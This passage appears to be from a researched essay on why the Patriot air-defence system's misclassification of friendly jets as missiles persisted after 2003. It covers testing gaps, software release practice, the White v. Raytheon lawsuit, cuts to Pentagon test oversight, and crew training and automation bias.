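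DOT&E kept asking for the flight test, partly to validate the models of anti-radiation missiles used in simulations. If a simulated missile flies differently from a real one, passing a test against it doesn't show that the classifier works, and designers may set the classifier's limits in the wrong place. In 2016 the Army again had no target available and postponed the flight to the PDB-8.1 tests in 2021. The request was still open at the end of 2017. DOT&E's lists of tests for fiscal years 2022 to 2025 include Patriot flights against ballistic missile, cruise missile and aircraft targets, but none against an anti-radiation missile.

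### Simulators without IFF, and skies without traffic

In 2005 DOT&E asked the Army for one or two more simulators so that tests could present realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft. The Army had bought a second simulator by 2007 but did not use both in an operational test until late 2009, and the two could cover only two of a battalion's batteries.

In 2006 DOT&E recommended upgrading the simulators to model IFF and electronic countermeasures such as jamming. The recommendation was still open in the 2012 report, when the operational test of PDB-7 was nearly over. A year later it was no longer listed, presumably because the Army had acted on it. The operational tests of PDB-6 and PDB-6.5, and probably most of the PDB-7 test, therefore relied on simulators that did not model IFF adequately.

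A simulator that cannot represent IFF replies cannot recreate the loss of the Tornado, which met the missile criteria partly because its transponder sent no replies. Tests with real aircraft could partly make up for this, and DOT&E expected some to fly in the PDB-6.5 test. DOT&E did not say in its report on that test how many did, or whether any flew with its transponder off.

In 2005, DOT&E also asked for Patriot to take part in joint and allied exercises with many types of aircraft. It repeated the request for years, and the request was still open in 2017. Such exercises would have exposed Patriot to air traffic close to that of a real war, including foreign aircraft that its designers might not have thought to simulate.

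Flight tests were also easier for crews than combat, because crews could know when a target was coming. From 2012 DOT&E asked the Army to launch targets without warning, at any time within a long period. In a PDB-7 flight test that year, the crews were not supposed to know when the targets took off, but they overheard the test range's radio. Crews who know that a target missile is on its way have good reason to believe a missile label, so such a test shows little about how they would treat a false one.

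### What the public reports leave out

DOT&E used to publish a list of unresolved recommendations on Patriot each year. The 2017 report lists ten from earlier years and three new ones. The 2018 report has only one recommendation, about the fit between the system and its operators, with no explanation of what happened to the others. The Army may have dealt with some of them, but their omission doesn't show that it did.

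The chapters also became shorter. The 2019 chapter, *Patriot Advanced Capability-3 (PAC-3)*, covers only cybersecurity. By 2022 Patriot had only a short passage in DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, a chapter on American missile defence as a whole. Secret reports contain the full results for PDB-7, PDB-8 and PDB-8.1, and may well give the rates and types of confusion that the public versions omit.

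An enemy who knew which objects Patriot confuses could exploit those errors, so secrecy has an obvious justification here. But in January 2022 DOT&E also put some unclassified details of its annual report into a version with restricted circulation. Dan Grazier of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Breaking Defense (2022) that this was "hiding unclassified information behind a pseudo classification". He was complaining about the whole report and did not single out Patriot.

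DOT&E last mentioned classification problems in connection with the 2015 ground tests. After that, either Patriot made fewer such mistakes or DOT&E stopped describing them in public. The public reports lack the detail needed to tell which, so they can't safely be read as showing that the error declined.

### The newest software, radar and command network

The annual report that DOT&E (2026) sent to Congress on 13 March 2026 covers a new release, Patriot Component Software Build 1.0. According to the report's entry *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, a Patriot system running this software found, tracked, classified and destroyed a manoeuvring target in June 2025. The target stood in for an aircraft and carried jamming equipment. DOT&E did not observe this developmental test. The result shows that the software could handle one hostile target under jamming, but gives no information about friendly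 aircraft. Operational testing was due to begin in fiscal year 2026.

The Army is also replacing Patriot's radar. The old one covers a single sector, while the new Lower Tier Air and Missile Defense Sensor has three faces and covers every direction at once. Its first operational assessment, in November 2023, was a three-day simulated air battle. The Army had not accredited the simulation, that is, formally accepted it as realistic enough for the purpose, and DOT&E ruled the assessment inadequate.

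A longer assessment followed from July to December 2024, with three prototypes. DOT&E's *Lower Tier Air and Missile Defense Sensor (LTAMDS)* reports that the simulation's accreditation was again not valid. The assessment therefore did not show how well the radar works against ballistic missiles or survives anti-radiation missiles, the two types of missile that Patriot mistook friendly jets for in 2003. It did produce enough data on aircraft and other air-breathing threats, but those findings are secret. DOT&E says publicly that the radar is "not currently suitable" because it broke down too often and took too long to set up and move.

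Army announcements are more favourable. Shephard Media's *US Army advances with the integration of PAC-3 MSE, LTAMDS and IBCS* quotes one saying the radar "detected, tracked and classified" stand-ins for a ballistic missile and a cruise missile. These tests are useful evidence that the radar can classify missiles correctly, but not that it can recognise friendly aircraft.

The new command network, the Integrated Air and Missile Defense Battle Command System, connects Patriot's radars and launchers with other Army radars. It could supply the shared air picture that crews lacked in 2003, and it resembles the follow-on network that Hawley mentioned alongside the Fire Coordination Center. The Army ran its main operational test in two phases in 2022. DOT&E's *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)* said the final assessment would be secret, so no public finding shows whether the network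 detects a battery's false label or passes it on to other units.

Tests that combine Patriot with other missile defences depend on a computer model of Patriot. DOT&E found that the Army's model, Battalion Simulation, was too immature for operational testing in 2020. In March 2026 those tests still had no accredited model of Patriot.

Oversight of the testing is uncertain. According to the congressional watchdog GAO, the new radar spent its early years in a fast-track programme for prototypes, which is outside DOT&E's formal mandate. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that Congress had ordered a report on how a reorganisation of DOT&E affected its testing. Congress had not received it as of May 2026.

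Combat could provide much of the evidence that tests have not. Patriot batteries in Ukraine have defended against Russian attacks in a war where Ukrainian aircraft also fly, so their recordings might show how often the software mislabels friendly jets. The US Army has data on Patriot's performance there, but DOT&E does not have access to it.

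## Why did software upgrades leave the error in place?

Between the 1991 Gulf War and the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Pentagon spent about $3 billion on improving and expanding Patriot, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005). After the 2003 shootdowns, the Army wrote the PDB-6 software largely to correct what had gone wrong. But Hawley reported in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests of new software, particularly when a test departed from its script and crews faced situations they had not trained for.

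The best-supported explanation for the years before 2003 is that the upgrades were mainly meant to improve Patriot's defence against ballistic missiles. After 2003, the error most likely persisted because it was technically hard to fix and because the release process allowed software with known faults into service. Patriot's origins and the secrecy around the system also mattered, but they explain less about the classification error.

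### A mode designed for nuclear war

Hawley asked an engineer at the main contractor for Patriot where the logic of Patriot's automatic mode had come from. The engineer said the developers had adapted it from Safeguard, the first operational American defence against ballistic missiles, which the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. Once someone had approved the start of an engagement, Safeguard's computer ran most of the battle by itself.

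This was a reasonable design for a nuclear war. Suppose that a missed missile would kill *L* people on average, that a wrong shot would kill *F*, and that *p* is the probability that the track is a real missile. Firing kills fewer people on average when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *L*). To use invented numbers, if a missed nuclear warhead would kill 100,000 people and a wrong shot would kill two, firing is the better choice even if the chance of a real missile is only one in 50,000. For a conventional missile that would kill ten people, the chance has to be above 17%. A system that fires on almost any missile label might therefore suit Safeguard but be reckless for Patriot.

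Hawley argues that the Army never fully grasped this difference. But he traces only the control of engagements to Safeguard, not the rules for classifying targets. Safeguard's influence helps to explain why a false label could lead straight to a launch, but not why the label was false. It also fits the F/A-18 case better than the Tornado case, because the battery that shot down the F/A-18 fired automatically once a launcher was ready, whereas a crew decided to fire on the Tornado.

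The Army could not simply remove the automatic mode. Hawley accepts that defence against a large missile attack needs a high level of automation, but he objects to how few chances the mode gave operators to intervene. Adding more would have meant redesigning the mode.

In his 2007 report, Hawley compared this with the Federal Aviation Administration's attempt to automate air traffic control in the 1990s. The agency gave up on its new system after spending more than $3.5 billion, when controllers were reluctant to accept it and tests suggested it might be too unreliable. Hawley feared Patriot's developers had likewise committed to a concept whose faults would be difficult and expensive to correct. The Army was in a harder position because it already had Patriot batteries in service and depended on them.

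### What the upgrades were for

In 1991 President George H. W. Bush told Raytheon's workers that Patriot had shot down 41 of 42 Iraqi Scuds. The following year, according to MIT Technology Review, a congressional investigation concluded that the true number was no more than four out of 47. Both assessments gave the Pentagon a reason to spend money on missile defence, either to expand a successful system's role against ballistic missiles or to make an unsuccessful one better at hitting them.

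The $3 billion paid for better software, better guidance and the PAC-3 interceptor. Hawley writes that the Army has used Patriot primarily against ballistic missiles since the Gulf War. Philip Coyle, the Pentagon's former head of operational testing, described the same priorities and said that preventing friendly fire came second to hitting the target.

Two of the three PAC-3 configurations included a package to improve classification. But the 1996 requirement for anti-radiation missiles set no limit on mislabelled aircraft, so developers had a stronger reason to find more missiles than to protect aircraft.

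Some upgrades also made new errors possible, because each kind of missile the software was programmed to recognise was another label it could wrongly give an aircraft. The original Patriot could mistake a friendly jet for a hostile one, but it could not mistake a jet for a ballistic missile and fire on it until the 1988 upgrade. Configuration 2 later added software to counter anti-radiation missiles. Five years after that, a battery destroyed the Tornado when the system labelled it an anti-radiation missile.

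Priorities are a weaker explanation for what happened after 2003, because the Army meant both PDB-6 and PDB-8 partly to address the causes of that year's shootdowns. Tests of both builds still found problems.

### A hard problem, half of it unmeasured

Because the flight profiles of aircraft and missiles overlap, developers looked to target recognition and artificial intelligence for better evidence of which was which. John Pike, director of the Washington think tank GlobalSecurity.org, told MIT Technology Review that the Army had never planned to operate so many Patriot batteries as close together as it did in combat. If Theodore Postol is right that neighbouring radars caused false tracks, the developers could not have found the fault by testing one battery alone. The single simulator in the PDB-6 test could not reproduce such interference either.

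Coyle was less forgiving, and told the magazine that software was Patriot's great weakness. He doubted that Raytheon had understood it in enough detail. The public evidence isn't enough to tell whether the problem was too hard for competent engineers or whether they did poor work on it. Nobody has published error rates for successive builds, so the upgrades may have made misclassification ten times rarer or hardly changed it.

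Hawley criticises developers for treating classification as a problem for the machine alone. The danger in battle depends on how often the software mislabels an aircraft and the crew fails to notice. If the software mislabels one aircraft in 5,000 and crews miss 40% of those errors, one aircraft in 12,500 is in danger. If an upgrade halves the software's error rate to one in 10,000, but crews come to trust it more and miss 80% of its errors, one aircraft in 12,500 is still in danger.

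These rates are hypothetical because the Army had not measured the crew's share. Without that figure, developers could not know whether better software made the whole system safer.

### How a better build can break cases that used to work

An upgrade can reduce the total number of mistakes and still introduce new ones. Suppose the Army plays recordings of 10,000 friendly flights through an old build and a new one. The old build labels 100 of the aircraft as missiles, and the new build labels 60.

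| | New build correct | New build wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old build correct** | 9,860 | 40 |
| **Old build wrong** | 80 | 20 |

The new build corrects 80 of the old build's mistakes, but it also mislabels 40 aircraft that the old build classified correctly. Machine-learning researchers call these 40 new mistakes "negative flips". Accuracy rises from 99% to 99.4%, as it would if the new build had corrected 40 mistakes and made no new ones. Testers can tell the two situations apart only by comparing the builds flight by flight.

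Operators who have worked with the old build for years may have learned when to doubt it, for example when a jet is descending towards the airfield behind them. But two-thirds of the new build's mistakes occur on flights that the old build handled correctly, so operators cannot rely on that experience to spot them.

Negative flips can occur in software with fixed rules as well as in systems that learn from data. In the invented rule for anti-radiation missiles, programmers might raise the minimum speed from 200 to 260 metres per second to protect landing jets, and widen the heading limit from 10 to 20 degrees to catch missiles that weave. The software would then stop classifying a silent jet descending straight towards the radar at 230 metres per second as a missile. But it would start misclassifying another silent jet, descending at 280 metres per second on a heading 15 degrees off, which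 the old rule had correctly treated as an aircraft.

The term comes from *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan and colleagues, 2021), an image-recognition paper that proposed training a new model to give extra weight to the examples the old model had got right. Two years earlier, *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal and colleagues, 2019) had shown that making a system more accurate can make the system and its user perform worse together, because the system no longer behaves as the user has learned to expect. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Ghiani and colleagues, 2025) studied harmful programs that a detector had caught before an update but missed afterwards, and adapted the 2021 training method to make such cases rarer.

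DOT&E's mixed verdicts on PDB-6.5 and PDB-7 are consistent with negative flips but don't prove them, because the verdicts cover whole engagements, including the crews' procedures. The excess of IFF queries in PDB-8 is a clearer case of an upgrade making something worse. To look for negative flips in classification, the Army would need to run the same recorded flights through successive builds, and no such comparison is public.

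### Release first, fix later

The Army can give new equipment a "conditional materiel release", which lets units receive it before the developer has corrected every known fault. Hawley's team came under "enormous pressure" to support such a release for PDB-6, with a promise that the problems would be fixed later. The Army had not yet acted on similar problems from earlier tests and from the war.

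According to Hawley, the request for release contained the usual assurances that all was well. It mostly ignored the problems with crew performance and training that the test had revealed, even though an Army board of inquiry had blamed similar problems for the 2003 shootdowns. Hawley was a direct witness, but he was also a party to the dispute, and he does not name the people who applied the pressure. His complaint is mainly about crews and training, so it is only indirect evidence of how the Army handled faults in the classification software.

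The Army had a reasonable case for releasing PDB-6. DOT&E had found that it worked with other air-defence systems much better than Patriot had in 2002. If the Army had waited until every problem was fixed, units would have had to keep using older software. A conditional release makes sense if the new build is safer than the old one and the promised corrections are made.

The Army had a procedure for correcting known deficiencies in equipment. The programme manager must submit a "get well" plan before the equipment can be released, and an independent evaluator monitors progress. Training had no such procedure, so its faults were easier to forget than faults in software. But Hawley notes that a shortage of money or other resources can delay even corrections covered by the procedure. The next software build, PDB-6.5, misclassified targets in ground tests less than two years after the PDB-6 test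 had ended.

By the time an operational test reveals a serious fault, it is usually too late to change the design. Hawley describes military procurement as an "irreversible waterfall" in which officials fix the requirements first, developers build to them, and most of the serious evaluation happens shortly before an approval deadline. Programme offices are judged mainly on schedule and spending, so there is rarely time or money to redesign and test again. Hawley wrote in 2017 that this was still true of Patriot and of the systems meant to succeed it.

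Testers can also miss faults by making a test easier. Hawley saw many events rewritten during the PDB-6 test, and he explains that planners often restrict or script a test to work around poorly trained crews. This keeps the test running but removes some of the surprises that expose brittle software. The incidents he describes in later tests happened mostly when events went off-script, so a closely scripted test could make a build look safer than it was.

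### The case against Raytheon

In 2007 Akiko Ohata White, the widow of the F/A-18 pilot Nathan White, sued Raytheon on behalf of his estate and their three children. The judge set out both sides' arguments in *White v. Raytheon Company* (Stearns, 2008). The family accused the company of negligence in designing and manufacturing Patriot, gross negligence, breach of warranty and violations of a Massachusetts consumer-protection law. All the claims depended on the allegation that a Patriot malfunction had caused the shootdown. The family said the system had misidentified friendly aircraft as enemy missiles "with alarming frequency" and that Raytheon had known this before White died.

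Raytheon said that the Army had set acceptable limits for how well Patriot identified targets, knew about its weaknesses and chose to deploy it anyway. A Raytheon director who had been an Army officer at Fort Bliss until 2005 said in a declaration that the Army had known of documented cases in which Patriot misidentified friendly vehicles as enemy targets. An Army spokesman responded that the director was referring to an already published report on distinguishing friend from foe. The declaration therefore does not establish whether the cases involved aircraft labelled as missiles.

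Raytheon also blamed decisions made during the war. It said the tactical director had failed to check the track's flight data before the launch, and nobody had ordered the interceptors to destroy themselves when the target began to evade them. It also said the Army had deployed its batteries in an untried arrangement and had not connected them to the rest of the air defences. Finally, the company cited the Army's finding that an "electromagnetic anomaly" had affected the battery, a conclusion the family would have had to challenge to prove a defect.

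If Raytheon's account of the Army's limits is correct, the error persisted partly because the Army had accepted it. A company that meets the agreed failure rate has little contractual reason to do better. Raytheon had an obvious interest in giving this account, and the specifications are secret. But the Army's 1996 test plan contained classified percentages for correct sorting, which supports the claim that some error was acceptable on paper.

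The court never ruled on whether Patriot was defective. Raytheon first argued that the decision to deploy Patriot was a political question that courts should not judge, but Judge Richard Stearns rejected that argument in December 2007. In September 2008, Army Secretary Peter Geren claimed that the case would expose state secrets. His claim covered Patriot's IFF and classification software, as well as the battery's orders and rules of engagement.

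Stearns dismissed the case on 17 December 2008. He accepted that the family could make an initial case from public information, but saw no way for Raytheon to defend itself fairly without revealing secrets. American law protects a military contractor from liability for a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers that only the contractor knew about. Raytheon could not show any of this without classified documents.

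In 1991 an appeals court also upheld the dismissal of an earlier claim that manufacturers, including Raytheon, had been negligent in making a missile defence system that failed to protect a Navy frigate. In *Zuckerbraun v. General Dynamics Corporation*, Judge Winter held that secrecy prevented the person suing from making even an initial case. Secrecy can therefore end a lawsuit whether the family or the company needs the classified evidence.

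This leaves manufacturers with little to fear from lawsuits over classification errors. But there is no evidence that Raytheon's engineers left a fault in place because they expected the courts to protect them. People working on the software could see secret specifications and test results that a jury could not. Secrecy does more to explain why outsiders can't tell whether later builds fixed the error than why the engineers failed to fix it.

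### Was IFF the better thing to fix?

Raytheon's spokesman, Guy Shields, told MIT Technology Review that two of the main failings in 2003, in combat identification (which includes IFF) and in awareness of the wider situation, went beyond Patriot. On this view, the military should have concentrated on making sure that friendly aircraft could identify themselves, and Patriot's classification software was a secondary problem.

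There are good arguments for improving IFF. The RAF board believed that an IFF reply would have saved the Tornado. Reliable IFF also protects aircraft from every weapon that uses it, not only Patriot. Tightening the missile criteria could make the software miss enemy missiles, whereas a better transponder protects friendly aircraft without that risk.

Losses like the Tornado's require both a missile-like flight profile and a silent transponder, so halving the chance of either one halves the number of such losses if the other stays the same. If repairing transponders costs less than improving the classifier, it makes sense to do that first.

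The IFF argument is harder to apply to the F/A-18. Raytheon told the court that White might not have switched on his transponder, citing a letter from the commander of US naval forces in the region. But the same letter said that an AWACS, an airborne radar aircraft, was correctly tracking White's jet as friendly. The Patriot battery had no link to receive that information, which could have saved him.

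If the missile track was false, as Hawley believes, IFF would not have helped. MIT Technology Review reports that two PAC-3 interceptors hit White's jet. This fits Hawley's account, which depends on the interceptor having its own seeker, as the PAC-3 does. Postol also said that two of the interceptors fired at friendly aircraft had made large course changes to reach them, but he did not say which two.

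Perfect IFF would therefore probably have saved the two men in the Tornado, but it might not have saved White. Shields also left out the Defense Science Board's third criticism, of Patriot's software, displays and way of operating. IFF may well have been the better first investment, but it could not replace work on false tracks and classification.

The board found that IFF, like the classification error, had not received a lasting fix. The importance of IFF therefore does not explain why the error remained, because that would require the military to have put its effort into IFF instead.

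### What must the Army retest now?

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its main policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Under the revised version, developers who change an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon after its initial operational test must test it again to make sure the change has not weakened critical safety features. This includes regression testing, which means repeating earlier software tests to check that what used to work still does. Developers must automate this where feasible and look for any new states in which the weapon can operate.

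Regression testing is the right check for negative flips, which are cases the old build got right and the new one gets wrong, but it finds only those that the repeated tests cover. The directive sets no maximum rate for mistaking aircraft for missiles. A build that makes this mistake could pass if the test set contained few friendly jets with silent transponders, or if testers compared only the overall accuracy of the two builds.

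The directive also requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Human-supervised systems that defend occupied sites against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from this approval, but they must still be tested. Patriot seems to be such a system.

DOT&E said in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that it and its partners would overhaul the Pentagon's policy, guidance and manuals on testing. They want to combine the separate tests by contractors, developers and operational testers so that weapons reach units sooner. Testers might then find faults while developers can still change the design, which would address Hawley's complaint about the waterfall. But combining the tests could also leave fewer independent checks.

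DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, has fewer people to supervise the testing of upgrades. CBS News reports that no weapon can legally go into full production without the office's approval. But a new Patriot software build goes to units that already have the equipment, and the Army decides when to release it. DOT&E influences these builds more by reviewing test plans, examining data and reporting its findings, all of which require staff.

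In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the Pentagon's testing-oversight office. The official reason, given in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), was that the office had redundant and non-essential functions that made it harder to deploy weapons quickly. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 the following January. Other accounts give different starting totals, such as 94 employees in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025), but agree that the order left 30 civilians.

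The recovery since then has been uneven. The land warfare group fell from 19 posts to four and had only five in January 2026, while the space and strategic warfare group fell from 14 to three and recovered to nine. GAO does not say which of them oversees Patriot.

In a letter published in August (Office of Senator Warren, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth to reverse the cuts. They quoted GAO's warning that weapons could now reach soldiers with "undocumented shortfalls". Some of the remaining staff told GAO that they had to cover more programmes, or kinds of warfare outside their expertise.

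The cuts also ended DOT&E's contractor support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that stores the office's test data. Staff could not access the central database for about two months and had trouble finding secure rooms for classified work. Both problems matter for a system like Patriot, because testers need the old results to find out what an upgrade has broken, and most of Patriot's results are secret.

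The number of programmes under DOT&E's oversight fell from 265 to 173 in fiscal year 2025, partly because DOT&E merged some entries on its list. Former officials told Defense One that the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety. The office judged 16 of 26 tests fully adequate that year, about the same share as in the previous nine years. But the fiscal year ended only four months after the cuts, too soon for much of their effect to show.

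Nobody has published evidence that the cuts have harmed the testing of Patriot. The first real indication may come from the operational test of Component Software Build 1.0, which was due to begin in fiscal year 2026. Access to aircraft, as well as staffing, constrains such tests. DOT&E reports that the Army no longer has its own fighter aircraft for testing how well its air defences track and identify targets, and has to borrow them from the other services.

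The public may not learn the results. By 31 July 2026 DOT&E had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website, according to the letter from Warren and Norcross. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) also reported the removal. The removed reports contain most of the public information on how Patriot's software has performed since PDB-6. The Project on Government Oversight (POGO) has put copies in its online archive.

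## Why did the known errors not reach doctrine, training and procedures?

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded Fort Bliss, emailed the Army Research Laboratory to ask, "How do you establish vigilance at the proper time?" He described a Patriot crew's day as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. Boards of inquiry had already examined what the crews did in the 2003 shootdowns. Vane wanted to know how the air-defence branch had reached the point where such losses were, in Hawley's words, "almost inevitable".

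### The Patriot Vigilance project

Vane's question led to the Patriot Vigilance project. Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn of 2004 reading the inquiry documents, interviewing people around Fort Bliss and watching Patriot crews train and operate. The team briefed Vane in October. Its method was a reasonable way to find out how the accidents happened, but it could not measure how much each cause contributed, because the team worked backwards from two known failures.

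The team's causal model begins with "undisciplined automation". Patriot's designers automated functions without working out how this would affect the operators, who were left with whatever jobs the computer could not handle. According to Hawley, designers and testers paid little attention to what those jobs were, whether a person could do them, how to train for them, or how reliably the crew and the machine together would reach the right decision.

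The Army made this worse by not acknowledging the system's faults and by having what the classified inquiry reports called a "fascination with and blind faith in technology". If crews had known that tests had shown misclassification, they would have had a reason to hesitate over a missile label. But the information did not make it into operator training, published tactics, units' standard operating procedures or the way commanders ran air battles. Crews practised set routines and learned to trust the system, and the Army put inexperienced people in key seats in the battery and battalion vans. In the team's model, all this led to automation bias, meaning that crews accepted the system's labels without the checks the situation called for.

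Most of this inside account comes from Hawley, who had a stake in it because he had warned the Army before the war and was now explaining why the shootdowns should have been no surprise. The best outside check is the Defense Science Board, which reviewed Patriot's performance separately and reported a month after the briefing. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) quotes unclassified extracts in which the board asks for more operator control and for training with "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises". The board therefore agreed that the Army had not prepared crews for a system that could be wrong. Its public findings do not explain why test results failed to reach the trainers, and Hawley is the main source on that question.

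### Two routes for a test finding

When Hawley's team evaluated crew performance in the PDB-6 test, it saw that the Army had one route for findings about equipment faults and another for faults in training, doctrine or procedures.

| | Fault in hardware or software | Fault in training, doctrine or procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to fix it | The programme manager | Training and Doctrine Command for schools; Forces Command and other major commands for units |
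| What they owe in reply | A "get well" plan, as a condition of releasing the equipment | Nothing, not even an acknowledgement |
| Who follows it up | The Army's independent evaluator | Nobody, because there is no required plan to follow |

Suppose the software labels a friendly jet a ballistic missile during a test, and the crew fires a simulated interceptor at it. The evaluator can report both that the software gave the wrong label and that the crew did not check it.

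The wrong label goes to the programme manager, who must account for correcting it, even if the correction is late or fails.

Training and Doctrine Command would have to add the crew's failure to check the label to its courses, Forces Command would have to make units practise the case, and battalions would have to change their written procedures. The evaluator can tell the two commands about the problem, but if they do nothing, the matter goes no further. After the PDB-6 test, the evaluator concluded that it had no authority to demand a plan from them. Hawley thought that only the Army's operations staff could demand one.

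The missing follow-up mattered because software corrections take years, and until they arrive, the safety of friendly aircraft depends on crews knowing which labels to doubt. The Army could have warned crews about known false labels long before it had better software, but its procedures enforced only software corrections.

After the PDB-6 test, the Army Evaluation Center concluded that the new software demanded more of operators than the Army's training standard prepared them for. Hawley writes that Patriot would be too complex for its crews to use effectively if training stayed the same. No command was required to give the evaluator a plan for correcting this, and the request to release PDB-6 mostly did not address the finding.

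Hawley describes the rules as they stood in 2007 and does not say whether the same rules applied in the 1990s. The weak training route is therefore a likely but unproven explanation for what crews did not know in 2003. It is also incomplete, because the training commands could act on what they heard without an order. Distance was not much of an obstacle either, since the Army trained its Patriot crews at Fort Bliss, where it also held some of the tests.

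### Setting problems aside as "training issues"

Some findings about crews never led to a request for action. Shortly before the PDB-6 test ended, the officer who represented Patriot's users in its development asked Hawley how 20 years of work on human factors had missed problems that were now so obvious. The Army had set up a programme, MANPRINT, in the mid-1980s to make sure equipment suited the soldiers who would use it. Hawley's team reviewed the old test reports and MANPRINT's assessments of Patriot.

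The early assessments dealt mainly with controls, displays and symbols, and relied heavily on questionnaires and interviews. Their methods changed little as the system became more automated. The team found no discussion of whether crews could still supervise Patriot effectively or had enough training to do so. Yet Hawley writes that such problems had begun to appear in test results. Both statements can be true if testers recorded crews' mistakes but nobody wrote down what they meant.

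Hawley says the usual response to poor crew performance was to dismiss it as an isolated training issue that schools or units could fix later. Most of the problems set aside this way never received any attention. He also criticises his own profession, which makes his criticism more credible than if he had blamed only the developers.

The Army encouraged this by classifying soldiers' performance in tests under "supportability", along with matters such as maintenance, rather than under system performance. Testers could then treat a crew's firing on a friendly jet as a staffing or training problem in a system that otherwise worked. During the PDB-6 test, Hawley's team met testers who thought questionnaires could cover most of the operators' side of the test. But operators new to a system often "don't know what they don't know", so a soldier who has never seen the software mislabel a jet is unlikely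 to report that the course should have covered it.

### Drills and a list of 109 sub-steps

Army courses start from a job analysis, which breaks a job down into the tasks a soldier must learn. The original analysis for fighting an air battle with Patriot had ten steps and 109 sub-steps, according to *Analysis of System Training Impact for Major Defense Acquisition Programs (MDAPs)* (Brooks, Ciavarelli and colleagues, 2012), a study by the Institute for Defense Analyses. The Army had not kept it up to date as Patriot's hardware and software changed.

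A test finding can get lost when the analysis behind a task list is out of date. If nobody adds "check whether a missile label could be an aircraft" to the list, instructors and examiners have no reason to cover it. Items on the list could also be too vague to help. One sub-step was to confirm training in IFF procedures, which a unit could do without finding out whether its operators understood them. Brooks and colleagues rely partly on Hawley for their account of Patriot, but they based this criticism on the task list itself.

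The Army's board of inquiry criticised Patriot training for teaching "rote drills" when crews needed judgement. It called the system "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Drills suit a job such as setting up a radar, where the steps always come in the same order, but in an air battle the next step depends on how the crew interpret what they see. Hawley and colleagues write that a trainee could meet the standard for every separate task and still be "clueless" about fighting the battle.

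The training equipment also had weaknesses. Patriot's consoles had a built-in program that simulated air battles. In a 1982 test, crews complained that it marked the wrong targets as selected and contained incorrect firing doctrine. According to Brooks and colleagues, it also could not pause or replay an exercise, or tell trainees how they had done. A crew that shot down a simulated friendly jet would therefore have needed a good instructor beside them to learn why.

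American Patriot crews qualified quickly. From conversations with specialists, Hawley and colleagues estimated that an officer could qualify as a tactical control officer about eight months after starting on Patriot. An enlisted assistant could qualify in about nine months, although maintenance took up more than half of the assistant's initial course. An Israeli Patriot control officer needed at least 31 months, with 15 months of courses and 16 in a unit. An American air traffic controller handling flights between airports needed 28 to 40 months.

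These comparisons suggest that American crews had little preparation, but they do not show how much they needed. Hawley and his co-authors do not claim that the Israelis had found the right length, and they give no evidence on whether Israeli crews made fewer mistakes. Aptitude may matter as well as experience. Brooks and colleagues summarise a RAND study that tested nearly all the Army's enlisted Patriot operators in simulated air battles, starting in late 1988. It found that scoring one category higher on the military's aptitude test made at least as much difference as an extra year of experience.

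Longer training would have helped with misclassification only if it had covered the subject. After 31 months of drills based on trusting the system, a crew might have been even less likely to question a label. Hawley and colleagues argue that operators need to know how reliable the automation is, what causes its errors and when they occur. It would have helped the crew that shot down the Tornado to know that a friendly jet with a silent transponder can look like an anti-radiation missile as it descends towards its base. Test records would have been an obvious source for such lessons if they recorded which aircraft the software had mislabelled and how those aircraft were flying.

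### Confidence after the Gulf War

After 1991 there was little demand for lessons about Patriot's errors. General Norman Schwarzkopf, the coalition commander, predicted that when historians wrote about the war "the Patriot system will be singled out as the key". *The Patriot Air Defense System*, an appendix to an Army history of the war, quotes him but also acknowledges that the system had weaknesses.

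Hawley says that the Army left the war "very full of itself" about Patriot and that this made it complacent. He says it then used less experienced crews and trained them less, but he gives no figures for either change. If he is right, the Army made its crews less able to catch the system's errors while it was relying more on automatic mode.

Congressional investigators did not share the Army's confidence in Patriot, but their dispute in 1992 was about its record against Scuds, not the risk to friendly aircraft. Patriot had not shot down a friendly aircraft in the 1991 Gulf War, so the close calls that Hawley mentions were easy to overlook.

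The RAF board of inquiry examined the Tornado case independently and found that training encouraged crews to react quickly and trust the system. Its finding is better evidence of what instructors taught than a general's praise.

### The warnings of 1992 and 1994

Hawley warned about relying on automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, but it found an audience only after the shootdowns. He gave a copy to the senior officer who had led the Army's inquiry. A few days later he saw it on the desk of a warrant officer, one of the inquiry's main technical specialists, who told him that it "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the war. This is Hawley's recollection, and readers cannot easily compare the paper's predictions with what happened because the 1992 version was unpublished.

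*Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense* (Hawley, 1994), a report published in the same period, is a better check. It describes work done for the Army between October 1992 and September 1993. Hawley later recalled that his project at Fort Bliss had ended in late 1992, so either there were two projects or he misremembered the date.

He wrote in the report that developers of automated air defences generally failed to allow for how automation affects operators and their training. When a computer takes over most of a job, operators can lose track of the situation and their skills can fade. If something abnormal happens, they may be slow to notice it and to act. Users also tended to train for automated systems much as they had for manual ones.

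Hawley had doubts even about Patriot's semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each engagement. The mode kept operators involved by requiring them to press keys and switches in response to the machine's decisions. He compared this with making routine log entries, which a person can do without thinking about what they mean. On this view, an operator may approve an engagement without making a separate decision about it.

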